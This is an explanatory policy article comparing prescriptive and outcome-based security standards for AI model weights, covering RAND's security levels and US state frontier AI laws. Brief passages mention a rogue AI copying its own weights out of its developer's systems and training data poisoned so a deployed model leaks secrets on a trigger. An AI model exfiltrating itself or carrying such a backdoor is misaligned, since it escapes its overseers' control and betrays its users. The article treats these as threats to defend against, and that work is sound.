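# Flexible and prescriptive security standards for AI model weights

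## Model weights and the ways a security rule can be written

A security standard for AI model weights sets rules to prevent unauthorized copying of a trained AI model. A prescriptive standard names the controls a firm must install, such as encryption or guarded data centres, while an outcome-based standard states the required result and lets the firm choose the controls. Some standards combine the two approaches by listing controls but allowing a firm to substitute others if it can show that they do the same job.

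### What a thief would take

Model weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts these numbers to improve its outputs. The weights are saved in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) focused on the weights because they are the product of nearly everything expensive about a model, including the data, the computing power and the algorithmic work. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids the cost of training and pays only to run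 the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thought this was harder to keep secret than the weights and could be inferred from them.

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice anything missing, and the thief can easily make more copies. A developer can cancel a stolen password or close a customer's account, but it cannot recall or disable a copy of the weights on someone else's machines. It also cannot see how people use that copy, because its monitoring runs on its own servers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights carry risks similar to those of deliberately published weights, potentially without any of the mitigations.

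RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The two counts are compatible if a leak is not the same as a theft. Both may be too low, because many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

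The weights file of a leading model takes up terabytes, which makes it slow to move and gives a defender a chance to notice a theft. A developer usually cannot keep the file offline, because customers use the model over the internet all day.

### Who might take it

A threat actor is anyone a defence has to stop. RAND sorts threat actors into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, from a hobbyist with a few days to a major state that has spent decades preparing. It puts insiders in the third class with criminal syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same. A disgruntled researcher has far less money than a syndicate but starts with access to the systems.

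A newer concern is that the model itself could be the attacker. The blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists a rogue AI system copying itself out among the dangers, and describes RAND's levels as protection against malicious humans. That description is fair, because the 2024 definitions are based on people and budgets, although some of the same controls, such as a cap on how fast data can leave, would also hinder a model. Interest in the problem has grown since. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank possible security work, and studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure it runs on came fifth for cost-effectiveness.

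### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level corresponds to one class of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has every security measure from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Resources behind one operation | Examples from RAND's list of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Best-effort encryption of weights; multi-factor authentication |
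| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and more access | Software interfaces that make copying hard; two independent security layers |
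| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

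Each level has a definition and a benchmark. The definition specifies an attacker and requires a system that can "likely thwart" it. At SL5, the system need only be one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of that attacker's operations. The benchmark is a list of controls that RAND estimated to be the minimum for meeting the definition.

To assign controls to security levels, RAND collected 38 ways of attacking a system that holds model weights and asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed the controls against each attack in the lowest level whose class of attacker scored above 1 for that attack. It adjusted the lists of controls in further rounds with the experts.

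A firm that implements the whole SL2 list can be fairly confident of SL2 protection, but it can be less sure that the SL5 list would provide SL5 protection. RAND's experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 list would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

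RAND also accepted that a firm might depart from a benchmark and still reach "similar goals in a slightly different way". It wanted the benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions without overriding them, and said the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak in a conversation. The original levels, for weights, are now called WSL1 to WSL5, and the new ones, for insights, are ISL1 to ISL5. A firm might aim for WSL4 but only ISL2 if it thinks its weights are the likelier target. The report also covers ways AI tools can help a thief. For example, an attacker can poison training data so that a deployed model reveals secrets when given a trigger.

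RAND has also revised its assessment of SL5, the top level of its scale. In 2024 it wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models and judges that developers could build them now with proven technology. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This does not make SL5 achievable for an ordinary commercial service, and the facilities still need detailed design and prototyping. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is not part of the RAND series, provides a list of controls based on SL5.

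Developers' current security levels are hard to establish. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but added that none of this was publicly stated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the point about limited public information, reporting that some developers have committed to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

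### Controls and what they are for

A control is a specific security measure. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* gives each of its controls for weights an identifier, a short instruction and a reason. The instruction to developers in control MW.CPMW-1, for example, is to encrypt weights "at rest and in transit", meaning in storage and while moving between machines. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it.

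A mitigation objective is a standard's statement of the result a listed control should achieve. For encryption of stored weights, a sensible objective would be that someone who obtains the disk or a copy of the stored file cannot read the weights. This would not cover theft by an attacker who has the key, or by one inside the running system, where the weights must be decrypted to run the model. RAND's 2024 benchmarks address that separately by adding confidential computing at SL4, which uses special hardware to protect data during use.

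How broadly an objective is written matters a great deal when a firm may substitute one control for another. RAND's fuller table of weight controls says encryption is meant to prevent unauthorised access to the model and its extraction. It gives nearly the same reason for badge systems, guards and keeping weights off local devices. If that wording were used as a mitigation objective, a firm could argue that its guards replace its encryption. RAND did not write the table for this purpose, and it rejects the inference in its 2024 report, which states that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Under the narrower objective of keeping a disk unreadable, guards would not qualify because they cannot protect a disk that has left the building.

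### One requirement in four forms

Suppose a rule-maker is worried about theft of stored weights and has encryption in mind. The most direct form is a named control:

> The developer shall encrypt every stored copy of the weights and keep the keys in a dedicated key management system.

An inspector can check compliance by looking at the storage and the key system, without judging whether the encryption would defeat any particular attacker. The rule could also be narrower, since one of RAND's controls calls specifically for hardware-based encryption.

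The second form keeps the named control and adds a right to substitute:

> The developer shall encrypt every stored copy of the weights and keep the keys in a dedicated key management system, or shall use another measure that achieves the same mitigation objective and document how it does so.

The added words are called a substitution clause, and the replacement is called a substitute control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows this kind of substitution for its listed security measures. A substitution clause may require a reason for not using the listed control or may accept any equivalent, and the proof required can range from a short memo to a full test.

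A third form requires a risk-management process:

> The developer shall identify how someone could steal stored weights, assess the likelihood and harm of theft, adopt safeguards in proportion to the risk, and review the assessment every year.

The text no longer mentions encryption. It requires an assessment, the safeguards that follow from it and a yearly review, though most firms that followed the process honestly would probably end up encrypting. In *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) offer a voluntary version of this method, which they do not intend as a replacement for compliance frameworks. The user answers questions about a system, and the tool suggests controls to fit.

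The last form is a bare outcome:

> The developer shall protect stored weights against theft by cybercrime syndicates and insiders.

This rule borrows its attacker from RAND's SL3. A rule-maker could instead impose a much vaguer duty by leaving the attacker out and asking only for "reasonable" protection. If the rule describes an attacker, testers can stage an authorised simulated attack of about that strength, known as an adversary test. Otherwise, the firm and whoever checks it must first agree on how strong an attack the weights should survive.

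A single document can mix these forms. RAND's scale defines each security level by an outcome and uses a set of named controls as the benchmark. A legislator who copied SL3 into law would have to decide whether the definition or the benchmark is binding, because a firm could have every listed control and still fail an adversary test, or pass the test with half the controls missing.

### Who decides whether a firm complies

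The choice of who judges compliance is separate from the choice among the four wordings. The firm can judge itself and sign a statement, an assessor (an outside professional) can check the firm and report on it, or a regulator (a public body with legal powers) can decide.

The wording of a rule does not determine who judges compliance. A rule could specify encryption down to the type of key system but let the firm certify its own compliance. Another could consist of the single sentence about syndicates and insiders but require a regulator to send in its own testers every year. People who call a standard "flexible" may mean the wording or the supervision, and an argument for loosening one is not automatically an argument for loosening the other.

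For model weights, methods of judging whether a developer meets a security standard are less developed than the wording of the standards. RAND's scale doesn't designate an assessor, so a developer that announces it has reached SL3 is relying on its own assessment unless it brings in an outside one. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems seventh among the most important priorities. This ranking warrants some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market.

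Who judges compliance matters most under a substitution clause. Anyone with access can see whether a file is encrypted, but it takes judgement to decide whether some other measure protects it equally well, and a firm that wants to avoid an expensive control has a reason to judge generously. Older fields differ in who makes that decision. Under US health-data rules, the firm approves its own substitute, while in payment-card security an outside assessor checks it. For US pipelines and chemical plants, a government regulator has made the decision, and for the power grid, non-profit bodies overseen by a federal regulator have done so.

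## Arguments for fixed controls and for a choice of controls

A regulator that names specific controls does most of the work of deciding what is adequate before any firm acts. If it states only an outcome, most of that work comes later, when someone has to judge whether the controls a firm has chosen are good enough.

### The cost of deciding early or late

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, based an economic analysis on when officials settle a law's content. He called a law a rule if they settle it before people act, as with a speed limit, and a standard if they settle it afterwards, as with a duty to drive carefully. Security practitioners use "standard" for both kinds of document. In Kaplow's terms, a prescriptive security standard is a rule and an outcome-based one is a standard.

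A rule takes more work to write than a standard, since somebody has to decide beforehand what everyone should do. But applying a standard takes more work each time, because the official has to research the particular case and the firm has to predict what the official will decide before it spends money on controls.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a prescriptive standard costs $2 million to write and $10,000 for each decision about whether a firm complies, while an outcome-based standard costs $500,000 to write and $60,000 per decision. The prescriptive standard costs $1.5 million more at the start but saves $50,000 per decision, so the two standards' total costs are equal at 30 decisions.

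| Decisions in the first year | Prescriptive text | Outcome-based text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.1 million | $1.1 million |
| 30 | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
| 50 | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 50, with the prescriptive text rewritten every six months | $4.5 million | $3.5 million |

At 50 decisions a year the prescriptive text is $1 million cheaper. If technology moves so fast that each version lasts only six months, the regulator pays for two drafts in the year and the advantage goes the other way. Over a longer period, 50 decisions a year save $2.5 million annually, so each $2 million version has to last nearly ten months to earn back its cost. (This assumes that the outcome-based text never needs rewriting, which is generous to it.)

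The same arithmetic applies to a substitution clause. The regulator still pays $2 million for the list, then $10,000 for each decision about a listed control and $60,000 for each decision about a substitute. With 10 substitutes among 50 decisions, the regulator spends $3 million in the year, which is less than under the outcome-based text. With 20 substitutes, the saving is gone. A right to substitute is therefore cheap if firms use it occasionally, but if they use it most of the time, the regulator is in effect running an outcome-based standard after also paying $2 million for a list.

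These sums leave out mistakes. A fixed list will make some firms buy protection they don't need and will miss attacks its drafters didn't foresee (lawyers call these problems overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness). An official applying an outcome-based requirement can avoid both errors but can also judge badly. For model weights, mistakes probably matter more than administrative costs, because the $1 million gap at 50 decisions is small next to the cost of training a leading model, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. If one approach gives noticeably better security, a regulator should choose it even when it costs more to run.

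### Whether anyone can measure the outcome

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer classified regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it applies. A regulator can require a firm to plan (management-based regulation), tell it what to do, or hold it to a result (performance-based regulation). Performance-based regulation suits cases where the regulator can measure the result. Coglianese and Lazer saw a case for management-based regulation where the regulator can't measure the result and firms differ too much for one list of measures to fit them all.

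Inspectors can measure pollution with a meter on a chimney, but they have no comparable way to measure security. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) makes this point while adapting an earlier scheme to data security. Nobody can count all the attacks under way, so a year without breaches might mean that defences were good or that no one attacked.

Security against weight theft is especially hard to judge by results, because there are almost no confirmed incidents. Suppose one developer has a 5% risk of theft each year and a careless rival has a 20% risk. The safer developer has a 77% chance of going five years without a theft, but the careless one still has a 33% chance. A regulator can therefore learn little from a clean record, and even less if some thefts go unnoticed.

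An outcome-based standard needs an outcome the regulator can measure. The number of thefts does not meet this condition, but the result of an adversary test can at some of RAND's levels. A large developer could pay for a test that fairly imitates the ten professional attackers considered at SL3. Nobody is going to stage an SL5 attack with 1,000 specialists. Testers can probe parts of an SL5 system, or assume an attacker is already inside, but the regulator would have to infer the rest. An outcome-based standard is therefore much easier to enforce at SL3 than at SL5. This is a problem because experts also disagree most about which controls to list at SL5.

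Requiring a plan avoids the measurement problem, since an inspector can read a plan. But an inspector can also approve a careful, well-documented plan that wouldn't stop any attacker. Thaw described a version of this approach in US health and finance law in which regulated firms also help write the regulations. He called it "a deliberate encoding of regulatory capture" and thought the expertise gained could be worth the risk.

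### The case for a middle position

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers nine safety practices that a government might require of developers of the most capable AI models, and how specific each requirement should be. It suggests that rules on reporting information to government could be quite specific, because officials already know roughly what to ask for. It says rules on testing models for dangerous abilities should stay abstract, because the methods are still changing. It puts security controls, including those for weights, "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum".

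Schuett and colleagues saw two reasons to keep security requirements abstract. Security controls are complex and depend on details of implementation, which makes general requirements hard to write well. It was also very unclear which AI-specific attacks were feasible and which defences worked. In favour of prescriptive requirements, they noted that experts had already drafted fairly prescriptive guidance, citing RAND's 2024 report. They credited this to national security experts, whose knowledge (some of it classified) carries over to AI, and suggested that regulators and standard-setting bodies draw on those experts to write the requirements.

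RAND's results suggest that a middle position between fixed controls and a choice of controls may combine two different answers, one for lower security levels and one for higher ones. A regulator could name the controls for SL1 and SL2, on which RAND's experts largely agreed, but a fixed list for SL4 and SL5 would have much weaker support.

For AI regulation as a whole, Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties oversee developers closely, and building up the regulators' expertise. They expected the regime to become more rule-based over time. Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions, and they accepted that a more rule-based approach might be better if any of these were wrong.

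Some of the assumptions look weaker for weight security than for AI safety in general. One is that regulators have limited expertise, which the same paper's passage on national security experts partly answers. Another is that safety practices are still at an early stage, which fits poorly with RAND's 2026 view that proven technology is enough to build specialised SL5 facilities.

The argument for a choice of controls also assumes that regulators are better at assessing a firm's practices than at specifying them. This seems right for an argument that a model is safe to release, for example, but less obviously right for a substitute control. To judge a novel replacement for encryption, an assessor has to know how an attacker would bypass it, and someone with that knowledge has most of what they need to write the requirement. Methods for judging substitutes are also still less developed than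 the standards themselves.

Schuett and colleagues assumed that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and acknowledged that this could support either rules or principles. It might favour rules, because firms would interpret a principle to suit themselves, or principles, because firms would game the rules. Developers have a commercial reason to guard their weights, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, so commercial interest alone will tend to produce too little security.

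The order they propose is also a choice. By their account, US nuclear regulation largely followed the reverse order, starting with concrete rules from in-house experts and later making them more principle-based.

### Arguments about weights in particular

The usual argument for letting firms choose their controls is that AI changes quickly, so a control that is sensible this year may be obsolete before a regulator can revise the list. A fixed list also discourages firms from inventing better controls, because they would have to install the listed ones anyway. The counterargument is that parts of a security system become outdated at different speeds. Multi-factor authentication and keeping weights only on servers will probably still make sense in five years. Specialised hardware for protecting weights during use is less settled, so a regulator could give firms more choice there.

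An example in Thaw's article complicates this division. US state laws of the time often exempted a firm from notifying customers about lost data if it had encrypted the data. Microsoft Office 2003 offered encryption with a 128-bit key, but a flaw made it easy to break for anyone holding two versions of the same file. Thaw thought a lost laptop containing two such versions would probably still have qualified for the exemption. The word "encryption" was too loose to exclude bad encryption, but a law that named a particular algorithm would have become outdated. He suggested that a legal text could refer to technical standards that a specialist body keeps up to date. A mitigation objective would also help, because a file that a thief can easily read fails the objective even if it is labelled as encrypted.

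The small number of regulated firms also seems to favour a choice of controls. If the rules cover between 5 and 15 companies, a regulator can get to know each one and has the resources to decide each case individually. Schuett and colleagues add that companies of this size can tolerate some legal uncertainty. But the cost in Kaplow's analysis depends on the number of decisions. Ten firms that each propose five substitutes a year produce 50 decisions, and each may concern an unusual system that the reviewer has never seen. The backlog at the US pipeline regulator showed that even a modest number of firms can overwhelm a regulator.

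The best argument for fixed controls is probably that attackers look for the weakest point. In a conference talk with the same title as his article, Thaw warned that if each organisation sets its own security, some will do it badly. Those "weak links" are also the least likely to respond to self-regulation. A thief who wants a leading model doesn't need to rob the best-defended developer if a careless one has something nearly as good. A list of compulsory controls sets a minimum standard that the careless developer must also meet.

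Each firm also has weak points of its own that a general list can't cover, such as an unusual connection between its training cluster and its office network. A firm that spends its budget on the list may have little left to secure that connection. This is a good reason to require a risk assessment on top of the list, but a much weaker reason to let the firm drop items from it. RAND's point that extra effort in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another also applies to substitute controls.

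People who favour choice also worry that identical defences will fail together. If a standard requires every developer to use the same key management product, one flaw in that product exposes them all. The strength of this argument depends on whether the main harm is the theft of many models or of any one model. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of losing their model to a given campaign of attacks. If their defences are identical and fail together, there is a 10% chance that the thief gets all ten models and a 90% chance that he gets none. If the defences fail independently, there is a 65% chance that he gets at least one.

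In this example, the expected number of stolen models is one whether firms' defences are identical or varied. Identical defences are safer if the first theft does most of the damage, which is plausible when the leading models are similar. Variety looks better if the models differ a lot, or if losing all ten would be far worse than losing one. A standard can also leave room for variety by listing a type of control without naming a product, and firms that are free to choose may all pick the same supplier anyway. Within a single firm, RAND's higher levels call for several independent security layers, so that one flaw isn't enough to expose the weights, and a prescriptive standard can require those layers directly.

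The last argument for choice is that firms know more than regulators. Thaw accepted this for data security, where he thought private companies had better information about threats and defences than regulators could get. For model weights, the knowledge is more divided. A developer knows its own systems and which controls would break them, but governments know more about how foreign intelligence services operate. Schuett and colleagues noted that many people in industry may be unfamiliar with such attackers. A developer could therefore understand how its substitute control works but misjudge who will attack it. A firm also knows what each control would cost, and a regulator mostly has to rely on what the firm tells it, so a developer could claim that a listed control is unworkable when it is merely expensive.

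### Thaw's comparison of US data-security laws

Thaw tried to test the two approaches on real breaches. He used federal law for health and finance, under which firms assess their risks and write their own security plans, to represent the flexible approach. For the prescriptive approach, which he called "directive", he used state laws that require firms to notify people whose data they lose. Those laws did not explicitly require any controls, but they exempted encrypted data, so firms treated them as an instruction to encrypt.

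Thaw took his cases from a public database of data breaches, which held 3,076 reports for 2000 to 2010, and kept the 2,107 US cases that fitted his criteria. Of these, 810 came from health and finance, which were already under the flexible laws when the notification laws arrived. The other 1,297 came from sectors with no earlier security regulation. Thaw assumed that from about summer 2008 firms knew about the notification laws and were reporting breaches as required. He then compared how fast reported breaches fell in the two groups up to the end of 2010.

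Breaches fell more slowly in health and finance, where the fitted line had a slope of −0.150, than in the other group, where the slope was −0.588, nearly four times as steep. Thaw interpreted the slower fall favorably. He reasoned that if both groups had the same incentives and resources and were heading for the same achievable minimum, the group whose breaches fell more slowly must have started closer to it. He therefore concluded that flexible and prescriptive law together may be "as much as four times more effective" than prescriptive law alone.

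The difference in slopes is limited evidence for this conclusion. Breaches would also fall more slowly if health and finance firms were worse at improving, and only the assumption about starting points rules that out. The slopes are based on breach counts that aren't adjusted for group size, and dividing each slope by its group's total number of breaches cuts the ratio to about 2.5. The health and finance slope also isn't statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.12), which Thaw attributed to some outlying months. He reported that moving the start date changed the size of the gap, but that health and finance always had the significantly shallower slope.

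The weak result matters more for Thaw's other claim, that adding the notification laws improved security in health and finance. His evidence for that claim is the decline itself, and the figures don't show whether there was one.

Even if his reading is right, the study compares a blend of both kinds of law with one kind alone, not a list of controls with a free choice of controls. The "prescriptive" law also amounted to one control, which makes it different from a weight-security standard that lists dozens.

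His interviews are more useful on this question. In 2008 and 2009, Thaw and his co-researchers interviewed nine chief information security officers at large companies for about two hours each. Five of them brought up the notification laws without being asked about them directly. One healthcare company had encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time. Another healthcare officer said the security budget had shifted almost entirely to encryption and away from defending against sophisticated network attacks: "If it moves, encrypt it." Thaw compared this to locking the bank vault and leaving the back window open.

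Naming a control may lead organizations to neglect unnamed ones. This risk is probably greatest when a law names a single control and offers a large reward for using it. It is probably smaller under a broad list like RAND's, though a broad list can also use up a budget.

The officers from health and finance liked flexible regulation and said it let them concentrate on the threats that mattered to them. But they complained that when regulators asked only for "reasonable" security and didn't explain what that meant, security staff struggled to justify spending or unpopular measures to their own management. A named control gives staff a specific requirement to cite. That could help a good deal at an AI developer in a hurry, where the security team is asking researchers to accept slower access to weights.

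In *A Flexible Approach to Cybersecurity Regulation*, Thaw (2013) recommended using the health-data model more widely, partly because of these interviews. The officers had told him that taking part in the rulemaking pushed agencies towards regulations that better served the public interest. They may be right, but they have a stake in the regulations because the regulations bind them.

The same article says that health regulators learned about notable failures to comply with their flexible security rule because the notification laws forced firms to report breaches. The flexible rule therefore depended on separate breach reporting, which will often fail for model weights because a developer can't report a theft it hasn't noticed.

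### Weak points under full compliance

Another way to test a list of controls is to assume that a firm follows it perfectly and ask what could still go wrong. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) did this for three US digital-security standards. Six researchers audited the standards line by line, according to the team's workshop slides. They identified 148 security issues of varying severity. Experts at organisations that use the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed that 36 were present in their own systems and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

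Those rates are high, but they cover only a third of the issues, and the other 99 had no such check. The study does show that a firm can comply fully and still have real security weaknesses, at least when it treats the standard as a literal checklist. Compliance experts confirmed to the researchers that this is common.

The study doesn't show that firms would do better without a fixed list of controls. It had no comparison group working under an outcome-based standard, and the same six researchers might have found as many faults in a firm's own security plan. The method also favors vague standards, because a detailed text gives reviewers more to find fault with. A line-by-line audit of "protect the weights against theft by cybercrime syndicates" would turn up almost nothing, but that wouldn't make the firm any safer.

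*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, looked at organisations that add their own security measures to fill real or perceived gaps in the compliance programmes they have to follow. A fixed list of controls therefore need not stop a firm from using its judgement, because a conscientious security team can treat the list as a minimum. The gaps matter most at a firm that does only what the list requires, and such a firm would probably also choose poorly if it were free to pick its own controls.

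The 2020 study also found no clearly defined process for reporting a security problem in a compliance standard, and the researchers had mixed success in getting the responsible bodies to change their standards. For weight security, this seems one of the easier problems to fix. Whoever publishes a list of controls can name a contact for reports of faults and set a deadline for answering them, whether or not the standard allows substitute controls.

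## US state laws and company policies that set only an outcome

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety policy, called a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover the security of model weights, but the laws don't require any specific controls, so each developer decides what to promise.

A company must have a framework if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Companies with less revenue that have trained such a model don't need a framework, but they must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

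### The same clause in three laws

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One subject is the use of cybersecurity to stop "internal or external parties" from altering or transferring "unreleased model weights" without permission.

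New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewritten text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's weights clause but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" weight security. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, also repeats the clause but uses California's weaker verb instead of "handles".

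| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What it must say about weight security | How the developer "approaches" it | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it | How the developer "approaches" it |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
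| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

(SB 53 sets no start date for the framework. The date in the table follows from California's usual practice, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes, of bringing new laws into force on the next 1 January. The Illinois law as a whole takes effect a year before its framework and audit duties.)

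These clauses are weaker than the outcome-only rule in the earlier encryption example, which required a developer to protect stored weights against crime syndicates and insiders. The three state laws mention secure weights as a result, but they require a firm only to describe its practices and then follow that description. A framework with no security practices would probably fail, because the laws define a framework as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, but one with a few weak practices might well pass.

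The clause also barely describes the attacker. "Internal or external parties" covers everyone from an ordinary employee to a foreign intelligence service, so a developer can't tell from it whether to build for SL2 or SL5.

The word "unreleased" could also be read in two ways. If it describes the model, the clause stops applying once customers can use the model, which would exclude most of the weights a thief would want. If it describes the weights, the clause still covers a model that the public uses over the internet while the developer keeps the weights secret. The second reading makes much more sense, and the laws support it by defining "model weight" separately. Still, a legislator copying the clause would do better to write "unpublished weights".

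### What counts as a breach

Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its framework, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. New York's law lists the same violations. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Illinois.

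A developer that lost the weights of its best model would have broken none of these duties if it had followed its framework faithfully, even if the framework was poor. A developer with excellent security could still be fined for breaking just one of its promises.

This gives firms a reason to promise little. Suppose two developers each leave one backup copy of their weights unencrypted. In its framework, the first developer says it protects weights with "measures appropriate to the risk", while the second says it encrypts every stored copy. The attorney general can prove the second developer's breach by pointing to the backup. To prove a breach by the first, the state would have to show that leaving the backup unencrypted was not appropriate to the risk, probably with expert witnesses on both sides.

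New York's phrase "in detail" should help here, because the attorney general could argue that the first framework is too vague to comply. California's wording gives weaker support for that argument. Firms have other reasons to be specific, such as reassuring large customers, but the penalty gives them a reason to be vague.

If a developer's framework promises that its security will withstand a crime syndicate, and authorised testers of about that strength extract the weights, the developer has arguably failed to comply with its own framework. A firm with cautious lawyers will therefore write that it "aims to" withstand such an attack. The rule on false statements might still apply to a firm that claims to have reached SL3 when it knows it hasn't, but the laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

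The fines are small for companies of this size. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue and $3 million is 0.6%. A finding that a company broke its own safety policy would probably harm the company more than the fine.

### When a developer must report a theft

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but weight theft counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

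Injury is a strange trigger for reporting weight theft. Suppose a criminal group copies a model in March, and somebody uses the copy in an attack that injures people in November. The developer has nothing to report under this heading until November, and even then only if it learns that the attackers used its model. The developer can't see how anyone uses a stolen copy, so it lacks much of the information it would need to know that a report is due.

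The first version of the RAISE Act would have covered more incidents. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, that version required developers to report incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and the compromise or release of model weights could cause such an incident. Under that definition, a developer might have had to report the March theft in March. The 2026 rewrite replaced the definition with California's.

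A narrow trigger spares officials from reports about every suspicious login, but legislators could have required a report whenever a developer has good reason to believe that someone has copied a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Few thefts have been confirmed, so this middle course would hardly overwhelm a state office, and regulators would learn something about which frameworks work.

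### Who could add minimum requirements

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation compared California's law unfavourably with the RAISE Act as the New York legislature had passed it. That version required "reasonable" safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, which the group thought would provide recourse against companies that failed to protect the public. The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures.

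New York's 2026 rewrite has no such duty of reasonable protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments met the governor's concerns by aligning the law with California's. The duty New York dropped was rather vague. Thaw's security officers had complained that a demand for "reasonable" security was hard to act on when regulators didn't explain it. But the duty would at least have let a court decide that a firm's security was unreasonable, which the new text doesn't do.

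The rewrite also created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules under the Act, which California lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI. The office can adopt rules to implement the Act, such as extra reporting or publication requirements. Under that wording, it could probably specify what a "detailed" account of weight security must contain, such as the attackers considered and the result of the last adversary test. A rule requiring every developer to encrypt its weights would be harder to justify as implementing the Act.

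In May 2026 the senator behind the rewrite introduced a second bill (New York State Senate, 2026), which would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. He seems to think that minimum standards need a separate law. The bill does not mention weights or specify whether the standards would name controls or outcomes. But under it the state, rather than the developer, would first judge what is good enough.

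Schuett and colleagues recommended combining abstract requirements with close oversight by regulators and third parties. California adopted the abstract requirements but not much of the oversight. Illinois has adopted more of the oversight.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois will require large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins note that neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

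The auditor assesses "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which requires the developer to have a framework and follow it. For weights, the auditor must therefore establish whether the framework describes the developer's security practices and whether the developer follows them. If the framework requires two people to approve every transfer of weights, the auditor can check the transfer records for approvals, but does not have to judge whether two approvals would stop a crime syndicate.

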